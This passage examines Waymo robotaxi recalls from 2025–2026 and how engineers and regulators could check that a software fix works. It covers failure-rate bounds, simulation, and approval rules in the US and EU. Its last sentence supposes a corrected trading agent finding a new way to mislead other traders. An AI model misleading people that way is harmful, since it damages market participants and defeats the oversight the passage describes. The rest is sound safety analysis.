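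On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA did so because most of the incidents that it knew of happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The agency will assess the fix and look for the causes of these later incidents. The schools counted 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

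The later incidents show that the fix did not end the violations, but they don't show whether it made them rarer. Suppose the fleet had 10 violations in the nine weeks before 17 November and 15 in the next 36 weeks of school. Then 60% of the violations came after the fix, although the weekly number fell from 1.1 to 0.4. If the fleet also grew, the rate per bus encounter fell further. If Waymo kept its cars away from schools during the later weeks, the rate per encounter might have risen.

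To distinguish these possibilities, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus. It asked Waymo for this figure, vehicle by vehicle, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The public doesn't even have the number of violations needed to calculate a rate, because NHTSA has marked its total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

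Waymo replied to the new inquiry that it had made significant improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a car can pass a bus unlawfully without getting a citation. For example, Waymo's own monitoring detected the first event that the company later linked to the fault, and that event led to no citation.

### Floods, closed lanes and hand signals

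Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026. The first covered about 3,800 vehicles and followed an incident on 20 April, when an unoccupied car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. On faster roads, the cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that could be impassable, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo had no permanent remedy at first, so it updated its maps and restricted where the cars could drive in bad weather.

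Waymo's June recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix had driven past signs saying a ramp was closed. Waymo limited freeway driving, then introduced measures to improve how its cars identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing a software fix on 16 June, and started returning to freeways on 25 June (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The company told Reuters that it had "identified an area of improvement" and had restricted its freeway service voluntarily (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones*, 2026).

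The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that California banned the cars from its freeways on 11 November and that Waymo then left freeways everywhere in the US.

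Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns the closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from those incidents and was still working on a remedy when it filed. The other recall concerns police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal. Waymo had finished updating the software to address this problem on 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company called the two recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach".

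| Recall filed | Unsafe behaviour | Vehicles | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software fix, complete on 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes | about 3,800 | At first, weather restrictions and new maps |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software fix, complete on 29 June |
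| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving until a remedy is ready |
| November 2026 | Mishandling manual traffic control | 4,488 | Software fix, complete on 6 November |

Earlier recalls dealt with poles and with towed vehicles, whose movements the software could predict wrongly. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating that collision separately and the inquiry has not led to a recall.

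The June and November freeway recalls appear to involve the same fault, but the cars may have entered closed lanes for different reasons. The autumn incidents involved a newer generation of Waymo's driving system as well as the one recalled in June. Either way, the June fix did not keep the fleet out of closed lanes, and Waymo learned this only after returning to freeways.

Taking the cars off freeways is crude, since it also prevents freeway trips they would have completed safely. But it is much easier to confirm than a software fix, because the cars' coordinates show whether any of them has entered a freeway. A car with a software fix may avoid closed lanes in several tests and still enter one later.

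### Which part of the software failed

None of these cases shows that a policy trained by reinforcement learning went wrong. Waymo's researchers have published driving policies trained partly by reinforcement learning. But the recall reports on school buses and construction zones don't mention reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much of the cars' software was trained that way. The reports describe the behaviour of a complete driving system, which also includes perception, prediction and possibly hand-written rules.

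The school-bus report comes closest to identifying a component. The new prediction method gave a wrong result, and the courtesy feature acted on it. Either component could be a neural network or ordinary code. If the courtesy feature is a hand-written rule, the case resembles a badly specified shield more than a faulty policy.

For the construction zones, Waymo wrote that the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The first would be a fault in choosing actions, and the second a fault in perception. The remedy addressed both, as well as the speed of a car that might be in such a zone. Combining these changes is a sensible way to make cars safer quickly, but it makes it harder to work out which change helped.

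In the flood case, the cars could detect a flooded lane and slow down for it, so the fault probably lay in the choice of action. The collision after the officer's hand signals suggests a problem with memory. A policy that uses only what is currently visible would lose the instruction as soon as a van drove in front of the officer. But the car may have remembered the signal and misjudged how long it applied.

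In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the sort of evidence that could settle such questions. For each school-bus incident, it requested video, the car's planned paths, its predictions for other road users, and an explanation of its decision. NHTSA also asked how Waymo detects stopped school buses and what part remote assistants play. Without this evidence, outsiders can't use the recalls to judge whether blocking, unlearning or repair works best on the road, because they don't know which of these, if any, Waymo's fixes resemble.

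### How many encounters are enough

Suppose a corrected car still passes a stopped school bus unlawfully with probability p in each encounter. If the encounters are independent, the probability of seeing no violation in n of them is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n encounters without a violation, engineers can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. This is the rule of thumb used earlier for driving logs. To show that the car fails fewer than once in 10,000 encounters, they need about 30,000 encounters without a violation.

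Collecting enough encounters could take most of a school year. If a fleet drives two million miles a week and meets a stopped school bus every 2,000 miles, it has 1,000 encounters a week, so it needs 30 weeks. The company will probably want to release new software during that time. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared with a change to general predictions, so engineers can't assume that a bound established for one release holds for the next.

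Even a good correction may not pass the test. A car that averages one violation per 20,000 encounters is twice as safe as the target requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a violation. After one violation, the 95% bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test needs about 47,000 encounters in total. If engineers change the software in response to the violation, they have to restart the count.

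Exposing a fix that doesn't work at all takes far less evidence. If the old software failed once in 500 encounters and the new software is no better, there is a 95% chance of at least one violation in the first 1,500. A company could install a fix in part of its fleet, wait for the first 1,500 encounters, and then decide whether to continue. Waymo's staged installation took 12 days. At the assumed rate, the whole fleet would have had about 1,700 encounters in that time, so the cars that already had the fix would have had fewer.

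The formula also holds only if someone notices every violation. If only one unlawful pass in five leads to a citation, a period with no citations gives a bound of 15/n instead of 3/n. With 10,000 encounters, the true rate could then be as high as one in 670.

The assumption that encounters are independent is the more troublesome one. Suppose the road layout at one bus stop in every hundred makes the car fail every time, and the fleet's 30,000 encounters took place at only 50 stops. There is a 61% chance that none of those 50 stops has such a layout, in which case the engineers would report a failure rate below one in 10,000, although the rate across all stops is one in 100. For a fault like this, the number of different stops matters much more than the number of encounters, so a company that expands to a new city should not rely on its old count.

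### What simulation can add

A simulator can run 30,000 bus encounters overnight. It can also put the old and new software in the same situation, which makes it good for showing what a correction has changed. But the 3/n bound applies only to the encounters it simulates. If one real encounter in 1,000 is of a kind that the simulator never produces, and the car always fails in it, the true failure rate is at least one in 1,000, however many simulated encounters go well.

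The Austin violation in January is an example of how this could happen. A simulator in which remote assistants always answer correctly would show the car waiting for the bus, as it should. To reproduce the violation, engineers would have to include human mistakes and know how common they are.

Simulation is more useful in combination with road data. Engineers can divide encounters into kinds, such as a bus ahead, an oncoming bus and a bus at a junction. The overall failure rate is then

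p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

where w is how common each kind is and p is how often the car fails in it. Driving logs supply the first number and simulation the second. If 2% of encounters are at junctions and the car fails in 1% of those, junctions contribute one failure in every 5,000 encounters. Simulating junctions many times measures the 1% much faster than waiting for them on the road.

The list may also miss kinds of encounter that nobody thought of. If engineers check n recorded encounters and every one fits a kind on the list, the same rule puts the share of encounters that fit no listed kind below 3/n. Getting that share below one in 10,000 would again take about 30,000 encounters, but these can come from before the correction, because they describe the traffic and not the policy. A company with years of recordings may already have enough. Older recordings are less reliable for this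 if the correction changes which situations the car gets into, for example by keeping it behind buses for longer.

The simulator also needs testing, most simply by running the old software on reconstructions of its known violations. If the old software waits for buses that it passed in reality, the simulator has left out whatever caused the violations, and a good result for the new software in that simulator is very weak evidence that the correction works. Waymo mentioned a "successful validation" before the school-bus fix went out in its recall report but didn't describe it. A week before that report, NHTSA had asked Waymo for the methods and results of all its relevant tests and simulations.

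### When a corrected system needs new tests or approval

In the US, a manufacturer can install a software fix without NHTSA's approval, but it has to report the defect and describe the remedy. If it has no remedy yet, as with the floods, it has to describe one later in an amended report. A recall is complete when the vehicles have received the remedy, so the school-bus recall was complete before Waymo filed it. NHTSA doesn't have to check whether the remedy works, but it can choose to, as it did with the recall query. Such a query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall.

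A state that issues permits can be stricter. California will keep its freeway restriction until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, so the company has to satisfy a regulator before its cars return to freeways there.

Once the high-risk rules in the European Union's AI Act apply to a system, any "substantial modification" to it requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects whether the system meets those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Providers can carry out the assessment themselves for some systems, including safety components that help to manage road traffic or electricity supply.

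Changes that a provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial, even if the system keeps learning in use. This favours corrections that engineers have prepared for. For example, a provider could document from the start that it will update a list of forbidden areas, and then add an area without a new assessment. Retraining the whole policy because of an unexpected law would be much harder to fit under this exception. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle-approval rules, so it would not directly determine when a corrected robotaxi needs approval.

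Trading firms in the EU have more specific duties. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must test a trading algorithm before first using it and again before any substantial update. The firm must run these tests in an environment separate from its live systems, and they must show, among other things, that the algorithm doesn't contribute to disorderly trading. Someone designated by senior management must then authorise the update. Before the algorithm goes live, the firm must also set limits on its trading, including the number of instruments it trades and the size and number of its orders. If a corrected agent has found a new way to mislead other traders, these limits reduce the damage it can do before anyone notices.
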